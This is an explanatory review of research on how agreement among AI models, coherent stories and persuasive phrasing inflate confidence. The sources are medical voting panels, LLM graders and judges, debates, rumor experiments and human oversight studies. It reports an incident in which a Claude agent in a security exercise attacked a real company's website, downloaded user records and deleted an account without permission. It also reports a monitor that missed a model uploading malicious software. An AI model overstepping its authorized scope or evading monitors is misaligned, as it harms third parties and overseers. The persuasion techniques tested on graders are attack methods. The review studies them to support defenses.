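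The proposed remedy is to challenge a unanimous answer with evidence against it. The system searches medical texts for passages that support other options, then gives the model those passages and has it answer eight more times. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed 14–27% of the time when it was wrong and 3–6% of the time when it was right. These changes depended on the passages, because asking the model to play devil's advocate without them changed none of the 746 majorities.

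A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but at least 73% of the wrong answers stayed the same when challenged. Wang and colleagues combined the challenge with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another. On MedQA, the system could then accept 55% of the unanimous answers and send the other 45% to a person. Of the accepted answers, 9.0% were wrong, compared with 13.4% of all unanimous answers. The challenge took longer than producing the original answers.

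### The same answer for different reasons

Agents can also agree on an answer while disagreeing about why it is right. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which three agents all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One says it stimulates the heart's beta receptors, another says it blocks muscarinic receptors, and the third says it stops the body from breaking down acetylcholine. These explanations are incompatible and only the second is correct, but counting votes gives all three answers equal weight as support for atropine.

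To see how debate changes agents' reasoning, Wang and Yang had three copies of Qwen2.5-72B answer about 500 questions from each of two medical sets, MedQA and the harder MedThink-Bench, and then debate for one round. They compared the explanations of agents that chose the same answer, matching each step in one to the closest step in the other. On MedThink-Bench, the share of matched steps that contradicted each other fell from 14.4% to 5.4% after debate, but the average similarity of the steps also fell, from 0.80 to 0.77. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion.

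The evidence for the illusion is mixed. On MedQA, the combined measure of agreement in reasoning barely changed. On MedThink-Bench, debate left about 14% of the questions without a majority answer, and the comparison excludes them. If those questions contained many contradictions, including them could turn the apparent fall into a rise.

Outright conflicts like the atropine example also seem to be rare. Wang and Yang examined the 50 correct answers with the least similar reasoning from each question set. After ordinary debate, agents relied on contradictory facts in only two of the MedQA cases and one of the MedThink-Bench cases. Their reasoning was different but compatible in 23 and 18 cases, respectively. Such differences aren't necessarily a fault, because the arguments may rest on separate evidence.

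Differences in wording can also look like differences in reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) compared six models on 150 MedQA questions. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but only 9% of the medical concepts they cited matched. Even repeated runs of a single model shared only 3–14% of their concepts, so much of the mismatch between models may come from how they phrase and select their reasons.

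Wang and Yang's proposed remedy requires each agent to support every claim with a named medical fact and to say whether it accepts the other agents' claims. This made the explanations much more similar, with an average similarity of 0.91 on MedThink-Bench. It also exposed more contradictory facts, which appeared in 15 of the 50 least similar cases there, compared with one after ordinary debate. A human reviewer could use those conflicts to decide what to check. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower than with independent voting, though the difference could be due to chance.

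In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang and colleagues tested whether agreement in reasoning predicts a right answer, using the MedQA questions on which all eight samples agreed. Their check on whether the explanations supported one another had an AUROC of 59, only a little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang and Yang didn't run such a test.

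## Why does a good story raise confidence beyond its evidence?

People often find a coherent explanation very convincing, even though coherence is only a weak sign that an answer is right. It is a weak sign partly because the details that make an explanation convincing also give it more ways to be wrong.

Suppose a driver tells the insurer that a closed bridge forced the van onto a side road, a storm flooded the road, the driver left the van there overnight, water reached the engine, and the engine failed as a result. If each link is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole account is true with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Two more links of the same strength would lower this to 48%. Adding a detail can never make the account more probable, because the probability of A and B together is at most the probability of A (the conjunction rule).

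The rule applies to the whole account, but the insurer may need only one part of it. If the policy covers flood damage regardless of why the van was there, the insurer should ask how likely flood damage is. A detail can raise that probability if honest claimants supply it more often than fraudsters do. A tow-truck receipt probably raises it because it is hard to fake, but anyone can mention a closed bridge.

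### The conjunction experiments

In the best-known problem from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then chose the more probable statement: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This violation of the conjunction rule is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well each description matches their picture of Linda, and that adding feminism improves the match.

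Expertise did little to prevent this error. When the two statements appeared in a longer list, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made it. Practicing doctors ranked symptoms by how likely they were for patients such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked the combination of an unlikely symptom and a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone.

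Causes and motives, which are common in stories, have a similar effect. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of participants, mostly professional analysts, estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their estimates averaged 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their estimates averaged 0.47%.

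In another problem, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than drug addiction, compared with 50% when the finding added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police.

People's confidence in a story depends on how its details connect as well as on the details themselves. Among students asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age described a second, unrelated man instead, the share fell to 29%.

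### Are these really errors?

Some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore changed the option to a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% still rated the conjunction higher. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the forecasters can't have made this mistake, because each group saw only one statement.

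But the second group's higher forecast may have been reasonable. Mentioning Poland may have reminded them of a route to a diplomatic break that the first group had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. This doesn't explain the choices about Linda, where participants saw both options.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many people don't take "probable" in its mathematical sense. The word can also mean plausible or conceivable, and a description of Linda's character would be pointless if the question were only about frequencies. They asked 18 students to paraphrase "probability" in the Linda problem, and only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical. When 20 other students estimated how many of 200 women fitted each description, none broke the conjunction rule. But this version also asks for estimates instead of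 rankings, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute a little under half of the usual improvement to that change.

Misreading the word "probability" can't explain all the errors. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The instructions never mentioned probability. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one also came up. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

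The two explanations have the same consequence for an automated system. If a person or model reports 80%, the case passes a 75% threshold whether the number means "plausible" or comes from bad reasoning. Asking for counts instead of percentages is an easy precaution. When the health survey asked for percentages, 65% of students broke the rule. Only 25% did when it asked for the number of men out of 100, and 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. These rates don't measure how common the fallacy is in daily life, since Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to provoke it.

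### How jurors turn evidence into a story

According to the story model, which the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed in the 1980s, jurors arrange the pieces of evidence presented at trial into a story about what happened and why, and fill the gaps with their own assumptions. They then choose the verdict that best matches the story. Their confidence depends on how much of the evidence the story covers, how coherent it is, and whether they can think of a rival story.

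In 1988, Pennington and Hastie gave mock jurors the same evidence about a killing in different orders. Evidence in "story order" followed the sequence of events, while evidence in "witness order" came one witness at a time, as it does in court. 78% of jurors voted to convict when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, compared with 31% when only the defense's was. When both sides' evidence was in the same order, about 60% did. The order alone changed the verdicts, so an account can mislead without containing anything false.

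Stories are also associated with persuasion outside the laboratory. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) studied 963,253 comments on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions and mark the comments that change their minds. A comment that scored one standard deviation higher on a measure of storytelling had 57% higher odds of changing the reader's mind, after allowing for its length and for differences between users. Comments that made readers curious about missing information were especially likely to change minds. This is a correlation, and earlier studies of the same forum found weaker effects. We also can't tell from this study whether the readers who changed their minds became more accurate.

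### When a story is the best guide available

Samuel Johnson, Avri Bilovich and David Tuckett defend the use of stories in their conviction narrative theory, published in 2023. They argue that many important decisions involve radical uncertainty, in which people can't list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. People then use stories to explain their situation, imagine where each choice would lead, and judge how they feel about that future. A story that feels right gives them enough conviction to act and helps them win others' support.

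The theory gives good reasons for relying on stories to make a choice when there is no basis for calculation. But it doesn't show that the conviction they produce matches the chance of being right. A founder may need to feel sure to start a company, but that feeling isn't a reason for an investor to assume a 90% chance of success. An insurer with thousands of settled claims, by contrast, can check how often similar accounts turned out to be true.

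Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability, but they object to using a scenario as the main way to estimate a probability. A plan that needs a series of likely steps makes a good story, but it can fail in many separate ways that are each unlikely. People therefore tend to overestimate its chance of success.

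### Persuading a model that grades mathematics

Language models can also respond to wording that doesn't affect whether an answer is right. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 models grade mathematical solutions from 0 to 5. GPT-4o, instructed to include mistakes, wrote the solutions for up to 540 questions from six sets. The researchers then added seven kinds of persuasive phrases to the solutions without changing the mathematics.

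They report detailed results for four of the graders: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two versions of Qwen 2.5. With six question sets, this gives 24 tests of each technique. The last column shows the average change in score over all 24.

| Technique | What the added phrase does | Tests in which scores rose | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claims that the grader approved similar reasoning before | 22 | +3.2% |
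| Reciprocity | Asks for effort to be rewarded | 23 | +2.2% |
| Identity | Appeals to the grader's role as a logical model | 20 | +1.8% |
| Authority | Claims that an expert checked the solution | 18 | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praises the grader's expertise | 16 | +0.4% |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 11 | −0.7% |
| Pity | Mentions difficult circumstances | 7 | −1.0% |

Appeals to consistency worked best, although the grader had no past judgments to be consistent with. Hwang and colleagues report that these appeals raised scores by 3.55% on average, counting only the tests in which scores rose. The average across all tests is slightly lower. Either way, the effect is a little over a tenth of a point on the five-point scale, which would matter mostly for solutions close to a pass mark. Pairs of techniques had a larger effect, and combining consistency with identity raised one model's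 scores by 6% to 11%.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every grader was vulnerable, but GPT-4o raised its scores in only 14 of its 42 tests and lowered them in the other 28. Claims of majority support lowered its scores on all six question sets. Lowering scores is a different kind of bias from raising them, since a fair grader would ignore the phrases.

The scores without any persuasion may be more worrying. Wrong solutions earned between 2.6 and 4.4 points out of 5, depending on the grader and the question set. Some of those points could be fair credit for correct steps, but reviewers had kept only solutions with coherent reasoning. A company that took a high score as a sign of a correct answer would have accepted many of the wrong solutions.

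Telling the grader to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the bias worse, because it included the persuasive phrases in its justification. That justification may also sway anyone who later reads it. The experiment tested these remedies on only one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, and all the graders date from April 2025 or earlier.

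### Better advocates win more often

Many decisions depend on weighing arguments, unlike mathematical problems, whose solutions are right or wrong. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, studied 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales, each with at least one dissenting judge. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty judge set-ups, which were different models or the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then read the facts with one argument for each side and decided the case.

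Each advocate argued both sides of every case, so each would win half the time if the quality of its arguments made no difference. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, faced the weakest, GPT-4o, it won between 63% and 91% of the time. For the large commercial models, the range was 66% to 79%.

A judge should respond to better arguments, so these figures aren't proof of a fault. Legal substance did affect the outcomes somewhat. Suttle and Lillis had advocates argue against copies of themselves, giving only one copy the arguments from the real case. The copy with those arguments won more often in all eight pairings, though usually by a small margin.

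Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments only partly shared the model judges' preferences. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest overall. The model judges rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are an uncertain standard, but the models seem to respond to some features of an argument that lawyers don't value.

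### Both debaters expect to win

Arguing for a position can also raise the advocate's own confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the debaters privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. They could read the opponent's speeches from earlier rounds.

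Exactly one of the two sides wins each debate, so if the models were calibrated, their average confidence that they would win would be 50%. It was 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% at the end.

In 37 of the 60 debates, both sides finished at least 75% confident of winning. These debates show that the confident debaters were overconfident on average, though a single one would prove little, since each side might have good reasons that the other hasn't seen. The 37 debates had 74 confident debaters and only 37 winners. Even if each of the other 23 debates had one confident debater who won, only 60 of the 97 confident debaters would have won, or 62%, which is lower than their stated confidence of at least 75%.

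This argument doesn't depend on the AI judges' verdicts, which often disagreed and favored the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. A calibrated debater could allow for that preference by giving itself a 70% chance of winning when opposing and 30% when proposing, and its average confidence would still be 50%.

Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told that their opponent was equally capable, their confidence in winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. The experiment doesn't establish why. It may be that each speech gives the debater a fuller case for its own side, which it then treats as evidence when it rates its chances.

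### Does hearing the other side help?

The debaters became more confident after reading opposing arguments, so exposure to the other side isn't enough to correct overconfidence in a model that is defending a position. Telling debaters to consider why their opponent could win, as well as why they would win themselves, helped more. With that instruction, their confidence rose by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, though this was still 20 points too high.

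A judge who isn't defending either side may benefit more from hearing both. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. Weaker models acting as judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, up from 48% without help, and people did so 88% of the time, up from 60%. These questions had right answers, and the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations. Disputed legal cases don't have right answers, and the arguments in them often can't be supported with verified quotations.

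Suttle and Lillis compared one-sided and two-sided arguments on their legal cases. Each model first decided a case from the facts alone, then received an argument written by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. In one condition the input contained only the facts and the argument, and in another it also included the model's earlier decision. A separate test gave the models arguments for both sides and then reversed the order of the arguments.

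| Judge | Changed after one-sided argument | Changed when its earlier decision was also shown | Changed when the order of two sides was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74% | 46% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% | 58% |

A single good argument overturned most decisions by the smaller and open-weight models, but few by the large commercial ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception when it saw its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user, and argue that it largely disappears with two advocates because there is no single user's view to agree with.

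Hearing both sides helps only if the judge can tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the least affected by the quality of the advocates, probably because it decided almost at random rather than because it judged independently. Most one-sided arguments swayed it, and more than half of its decisions changed with the order of the two sides.

Some of the changes in the last column would have happened without any reordering. Two identical runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro could differ up to 15% of the time, based on how consistently it answered with no arguments, so its 11% change rate may be ordinary randomness. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that limit is about 6%, well below its 18% change rate.

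The legal cases have no agreed right answers, so they can't show whether a second argument makes decisions more accurate. A company can still check its decisions by running each case with the arguments in both orders and sending it to a person if the decision changes.

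## Can true facts mislead a whole panel of models?

A set of true statements can suggest a conclusion that none of them establishes, and readers tend to fill the gap themselves, as jurors do with a trial story. If every model on a panel fills it in the same way, the conclusion looks safe both because each fact checks out and because the models all agree. Narrative pressure produces the conclusion, and consensus acceleration then makes it look confirmed.

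Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested this with short posts based on accurate Twitter reports. They selected and ordered the posts to suggest a rumor the posts did not establish.

### The rumor experiment

The rumors came from six events in 2014 and 2015, including the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, the Sydney café siege and the Germanwings crash. The dataset's fact-checking labels marked them as false or unverified. Fourteen models took part, with five separate runs per rumor. In each run, the model first received only the posts, gave its account of what had happened and why, and stated its confidence. It then received the rumor and judged whether the posts supported it.

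Hu and colleagues describe a test of 1,090 rumors, but the results appear to come from 158. For example, the dataset lists 126 rumors about Vladimir Putin's disappearance from public view in 2015, but most of the models' percentages for that event are multiples of one-thirtieth, as six rumors with five runs each would produce. The other events fit the same pattern, and the implied rumor counts add up to 158, the number the researchers kept elsewhere in the study after removing duplicates.

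Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumor in more than 65% of runs. The table shows six of the models. Its last column counts Sydney runs in which the model reported at least 80% confidence in its first reading and then accepted the rumor.

| Model | Accepted, all events | Accepted, Sydney | Accepted after a confident first reading, Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5% | 98.8% | 72.0% |
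| GPT-4.1 nano | 85.5% | 94.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7% | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 64.8% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.4% | 59.4% | 53.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4% | 34.5% | 10.3% |

In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the model gave a confident first reading and then accepted the rumor in at least half of all runs. The model gave its confidence before seeing the rumor, so this doesn't directly measure overconfidence about the rumor. But it shows how little a confidence threshold might help. In the Sydney runs, ignoring every report below 80% confidence would have removed about 70% of Claude Haiku 4.5's acceptances but only 6% of GPT-4.1's.

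The posts caused most of the acceptance. In a separate test, three small models had to judge the rumors on the evidence provided. They called the rumors true in 57% to 89% of answers when they had the posts, but in at most 5.5% when they had none. When they had no posts but could use their general knowledge, they called the rumors true in 6% to 20% of answers. Asking models to reason step by step raised acceptance of the Charlie Hebdo rumors by 3 points in one model and 7 points in another.

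Some of these acceptances may be less serious than they look. The models had to answer true or false, with no option to rate a rumor as somewhat more likely given the posts. The researchers' classifier also flagged 6.3% of the sets of posts as containing a post that, if accurate, would prove the rumor true.

The models are also old or small by current standards. An earlier version of the study, *Lying with Truths* (2026), reported the same results for individual models in January. The newest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the fewest rumors, and the largest GPT-4.1 model accepted fewer than the smaller versions. But the larger Qwen models accepted more than the smaller ones.

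### Thirteen people or thirteen hostages

In December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a Sydney café, and one rumor was that there were 13 of them. The six posts described police surrounding the café, people visible through the windows, and a count of 13 people. One model reported 88% confidence in its first reading and then accepted the rumor, on the grounds that multiple sources indicated 13 hostages.

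To get from 13 people to 13 hostages, a reader has to assume that everyone counted was a hostage and that no hostages were left out. If these assumptions were independent and each 80% likely, the chance that both were true would be only 64%.

Whether the rumor was true also depends on the time of day. The gunman took 18 people hostage in the morning, and five had escaped by 5 p.m., so the figure of 13 was wrong until late afternoon and right from then until about 2 a.m. A reader could verify every post and still not know whether the rumor was true at the time it referred to.

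The Charlie Hebdo posts had a similar gap because they didn't give the order of the deaths. They placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, near the start of the attack and later reported his death, and a model concluded that he was the first victim.

### Why more readers don't close the gap

Three of the five runs accepted the Sydney rumor, so a majority vote came out in favor of it. A separate judge model then read the original posts and the five reports, and it also accepted the rumor.

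This was typical. Depending on the model family, the majority accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumors, and the judge accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. The judge sometimes caught a mistake. In one example, about a 2014 shooting in Ottawa, four of five runs accepted a rumor that the suspect had converted to Islam, but the judge rejected it.

A majority vote is wrong more often than a single voter when voters are usually wrong and their errors are independent. On average, the 14 models accepted the rumor in about 73% of runs. If five independent voters each accepted a rumor with that probability, the majority would accept it 87% of the time. The actual majorities accepted rumors at rates much closer to those of single runs, which suggests that the runs mostly agreed on which rumors to accept.

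Each of these panels consisted of five runs of one model. A mixed panel might share fewer errors, but it probably wouldn't have solved the problem, because most of the tested models in each of the four families accepted most of the rumors. A stronger judge might have helped more, since the judge in this test, DeepSeek-R1-14B, is a small model that accepted 77% of the rumors when it read the posts alone.

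The main difficulty is that the missing fact isn't in the posts, so additional readers can't supply it, though they can catch a misreading. Five models reading the same posts should count as one source, like the five colleagues who had all heard about the bridge from one taxi driver.

### How an inference comes back as corroboration

The shared source becomes harder to see once the readers publish their conclusions. Three runs accepted the Sydney rumor, and a model that saw only their conclusions would find what looked like three separate confirmations of 13 hostages, with no sign that all three relied on the same ambiguous count. Hu and colleagues warn about this, but they tested only one step of review, in which the judge could still read the original posts. Their simulation also left out people who might have posted a correction.

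Other experiments show that models can treat repetition as corroboration. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models several copies of one news report. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when three copies came from one outlet, but 71% when the copies came from three outlets. Another small model, phi4, accepted 21% of claims after one report, 62% after three copies from one outlet and 90% after three copies from three outlets. The additional outlets added no evidence because they all repeated the same report.

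Adding a note that the three reports had one source didn't reliably correct this. A model that understood the note would have treated the reports as one, but Llama 3.2 still accepted 74% of the claims and phi4 accepted 82%. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. It accepted 64% of the claims after a single report with no note but none after three reports with the note, and it also rejected true claims.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models gave exact repetitions much less weight than the same messages would have had separately. But analysts who draw the same inference will usually word it differently. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 69% of claims when identical copies came with a false note calling them independent, and 100% when the wording differed.

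*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* also found that a model adopts another source's mistake more often when it already considers that wrong answer plausible. This could make a shared gap particularly dangerous, because the next reader would probably have made the same inference that several analysts report.

### Influence is not the same as support

If one post has most of the influence, a possible defense is to find that post and treat it as suspicious. Hu and colleagues tested this on six small open-weight models. They measured a post's influence by showing a model only that post and recording how much the model's log odds for the rumor rose, compared with seeing no post.

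Removing the most influential post changed the verdict from true to false in 15.5% of the misleading sets, compared with 4.8% when the researchers removed another post at random. These sets weren't typical, because the researchers had chosen ones that misled a different model. Adding the influential post to ordinary reports about the same event didn't consistently make the rumor more believable, so its effect depended on the posts around it.

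Another possible warning sign was how much influence varied from post to post. It tended to vary more in misleading sets than in ordinary reports, and this variation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 72, where 50 is no better than chance. An insurer could be tempted to use it to flag misleading claims.

To see whether the alarm would also go off for sound arguments, Hu and colleagues built artificial worlds in which a computer could check what the evidence established. Each world was a network of things linked by relations such as "happened before" or "is inside". For example, if a bell rang before a door opened, and the door opened before the lights failed, the bell must have rung before the lights failed. But if we know only that the bell rang before the door opened and before the lights failed, we can't tell whether the door opened before the lights failed.

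The researchers had models write up facts from these worlds as narratives. Some narratives established their conclusion (supported), and others only suggested it (misleading). Across three models, using variation in influence to tell the misleading narratives from the supported ones gave an AUROC between 28 and 51, so influence varied about as much in the supported narratives, or more.

A cutoff that flagged 10% of sets of short, plain statements flagged 81% to 100% of the supported narratives and 73% to 100% of the misleading ones, depending on the model. The alarm seems to have responded to facts written as a long story, whether or not the story justified its conclusion.

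A post can therefore be influential because it is decisive evidence or because it leads readers to guess. In the Sydney case, a police statement that 13 people were being held would rightly have been influential, but the bare count was influential because readers filled in the missing connection themselves. Measuring how much each post changes a model's judgment can help a reviewer decide where to look, but the reviewer still has to work out what the post establishes.

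### A monitor that asks for direct support

Hu and colleagues propose a remedy, Grounded Monitor, which checks the posts against a claim before a model judges the claim. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, sorts the posts into four categories: those that would establish the claim on their own if accurate, those that only suggest it, those that count against it, and those that have no bearing on it.

The monitor raises an alarm if the posts promote the claim overall but none of them establishes it. For a set of six posts, those suggesting the claim must outnumber those against it by at least two, and no single post can be enough to establish it. The alarm adds a warning that the claim is unverified. In the test, the monitor also let the model answer "uncertain", which it couldn't do otherwise.

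Hu and colleagues tested the monitor on four small models, using 158 rumors and 80 true claims. They selected and ordered posts to promote the true claims in the same way as the rumors. A decision was correct if the model accepted a true claim or declined to accept a rumor. The monitor raised accuracy by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points when the posts used real names. When they replaced the names with fictional ones and generated new posts, the gain was 5.6 to 13.7 points.

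Much of this improvement could have come from greater caution, because a system that never accepted anything would have been right on all 158 rumors and scored 66.4%. The four monitored models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% with fictional names, and all four scored lower with real names. The test introduced the warning and the "uncertain" option together, so it can't separate their effects.

The monitor raised an alarm on 91.1% of the misleading sets and 4.4% of ordinary reports in chronological order. But most of the ordinary reports had little to do with the rumor, which made them easy to tell apart from the misleading sets. The true claims were a harder test, because only 38.8% of their sets contained a post that the monitor recognized as direct support. It could have raised a false alarm on up to 61% of them.

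The monitor is weakest on claims that need several facts together. For instance, showing that a plane descended rapidly may require two altitude readings, the time between them and confirmation that both belong to the same aircraft. Because no single reading establishes the claim, the monitor treats each one as only suggestive, even if together they prove it. The test included only eight true claims of this broader, interpretive kind, and the monitor found direct support for two.

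Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to link each step of an argument to its source and check that the steps lead to the conclusion, but they haven't tested this. The present version must be told which claim to check, and it doesn't check whether the posts are accurate. It may be most useful for simple factual claims, with a person reviewing the claims it flags instead of the system rejecting them automatically.

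### The company with the same name

Hu and colleagues cite a real incident in which an AI agent filled a gap in this way and then acted on its conclusion. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, describes the incident in its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The agent, Claude Opus 4.7, was taking part in a security exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name.

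The agent was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. It also wasn't told which systems belonged to the exercise. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the intended target, the agent found a real company with a nearly identical name. It recognized that the website was real but concluded that the company must be part of the exercise, because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network.

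Neither fact established that conclusion. The similar name was a coincidence. The internet was open, so the agent could reach almost any public website, and being able to reach this one had a likelihood ratio of about 1. It would have been strong evidence if the instructions had been right, because the agent could then have reached only sites that belonged to the exercise.

The agent attacked the site, downloaded user records and deleted a user account. Four separate runs made the same mistake about the same company. As a panel, they would all have agreed that the attack was within the exercise.

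Anthropic later replayed part of the incident with different information added. The table shows how often the agent took any action against the real site, and how often it went beyond reading pages or data, for example by changing data or trying to bypass a login.

| Information added | Any action against the site | Action beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Registration record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
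| Notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, because the agent already treated it as real. The agent lacked permission, and information about permission did change its behavior. In replays without that information, its reasoning included doubts about who owned the site or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

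More specific questions also exposed the gap. When Anthropic asked the agent whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the agent conceded every time that it did not cover one. This is weaker evidence than the replays because Anthropic found that the wording of its questions affected the answers.

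A list of permitted targets, supplied before the exercise began, could have made the scope clear. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic treated this and two other incidents mainly as operational failures and thought clear instructions about scope would likely have kept the models off the internet. The later report put more blame on the models and called Opus 4.7's conduct reckless because it attacked a system it knew was real without checking whether it had permission.

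Claude Mythos 5.1, a newer model, did better than Opus 4.7 when Anthropic replayed the moment at which Opus 4.7 found the real site. It held back in about 82% of attempts, compared with about 17% for Opus 4.7. The replays covered only the next step, so they don't show what Mythos 5.1 would have done over a whole exercise.

Anthropic also tested its monitors on these incidents. The new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have caught this one. But they would have missed a related incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole environment as a simulation.

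## Do human overseers correct the error or share it?

Companies often rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. The insurer might have a claims handler approve every payment, or decide only the doubtful cases. Either arrangement helps only if the handler sometimes disagrees with the models and is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, makes that less likely. People can also show the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, and discount good advice because it came from a machine.

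### How many advisers help

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied 348 Japanese-speaking crowd workers who received advice from one or more AIs. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Participants gave an answer, read each AI's prediction and a short explanation, and then answered again.

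The advisers were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the case. GPT-4o turned the main reasons for their predictions into prose. Every tree was right on exactly 70% of the cases, while the participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

Of the participants, 260 had one, three or five advisers. In the income task, those with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time on average, compared with 70.6% for those with one. In the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. In the reoffending task, the number of advisers made no clear difference.

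Five advisers were not reliably better than one in any task. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that the benefit stops at three, but each group had only about 30 people, so a small benefit or harm from the extra two could have gone unnoticed.

The other 88 participants had three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone. This changed neither accuracy nor how often people followed the advice.

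### Unanimous advice and a visible dissenter

Agreement among the advisers mattered more than their number. The table covers cases where participants had three advisers and their own first answer differed from the majority's. The middle column shows how often participants switched when the majority was right, and the last column shows how often they kept their first answer when the majority was wrong.

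| Task and panel | Switched to the right answer | Kept their own right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Income, unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income, split | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending, unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending, split | 31% | 75% |
| Dating, unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Dating, split | 37% | 65% |

In the income task, participants who started with the right answer gave it up 79% of the time when all three advisers were wrong. When one adviser agreed with them, they gave it up 40% of the time. But dissent also led people to reject good advice more often. They rejected the majority's correct answer 54% of the time when one adviser disagreed, compared with 10% when all three agreed.

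These effects largely cancelled out. When participants first disagreed with the majority, they ended up right 53% to 57% of the time after unanimous advice and 47% to 51% after split advice, depending on the task. The trees disagreed on different cases from those they agreed on, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dissent. A majority is also more likely to be wrong when the trees are split, so some extra caution was reasonable.

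With five advisers, participants' accuracy improved after a four-to-one split in all three tasks, but not after a three-to-two split in any of them. In the reoffending task, however, participants switched to a correct majority 68% of the time when it was unanimous but only 35% when one adviser dissented. Some participants in that task felt that they, not the AI, had to take responsibility for the decision.

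Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 6. With three advisers, unanimous advice raised confidence by 0.4 to 0.5 points, and split advice lowered it by about 0.2. These changes make sense, since unanimous advice is usually better evidence. But the ratings aren't probabilities, so we can't tell from them whether confidence rose too far.

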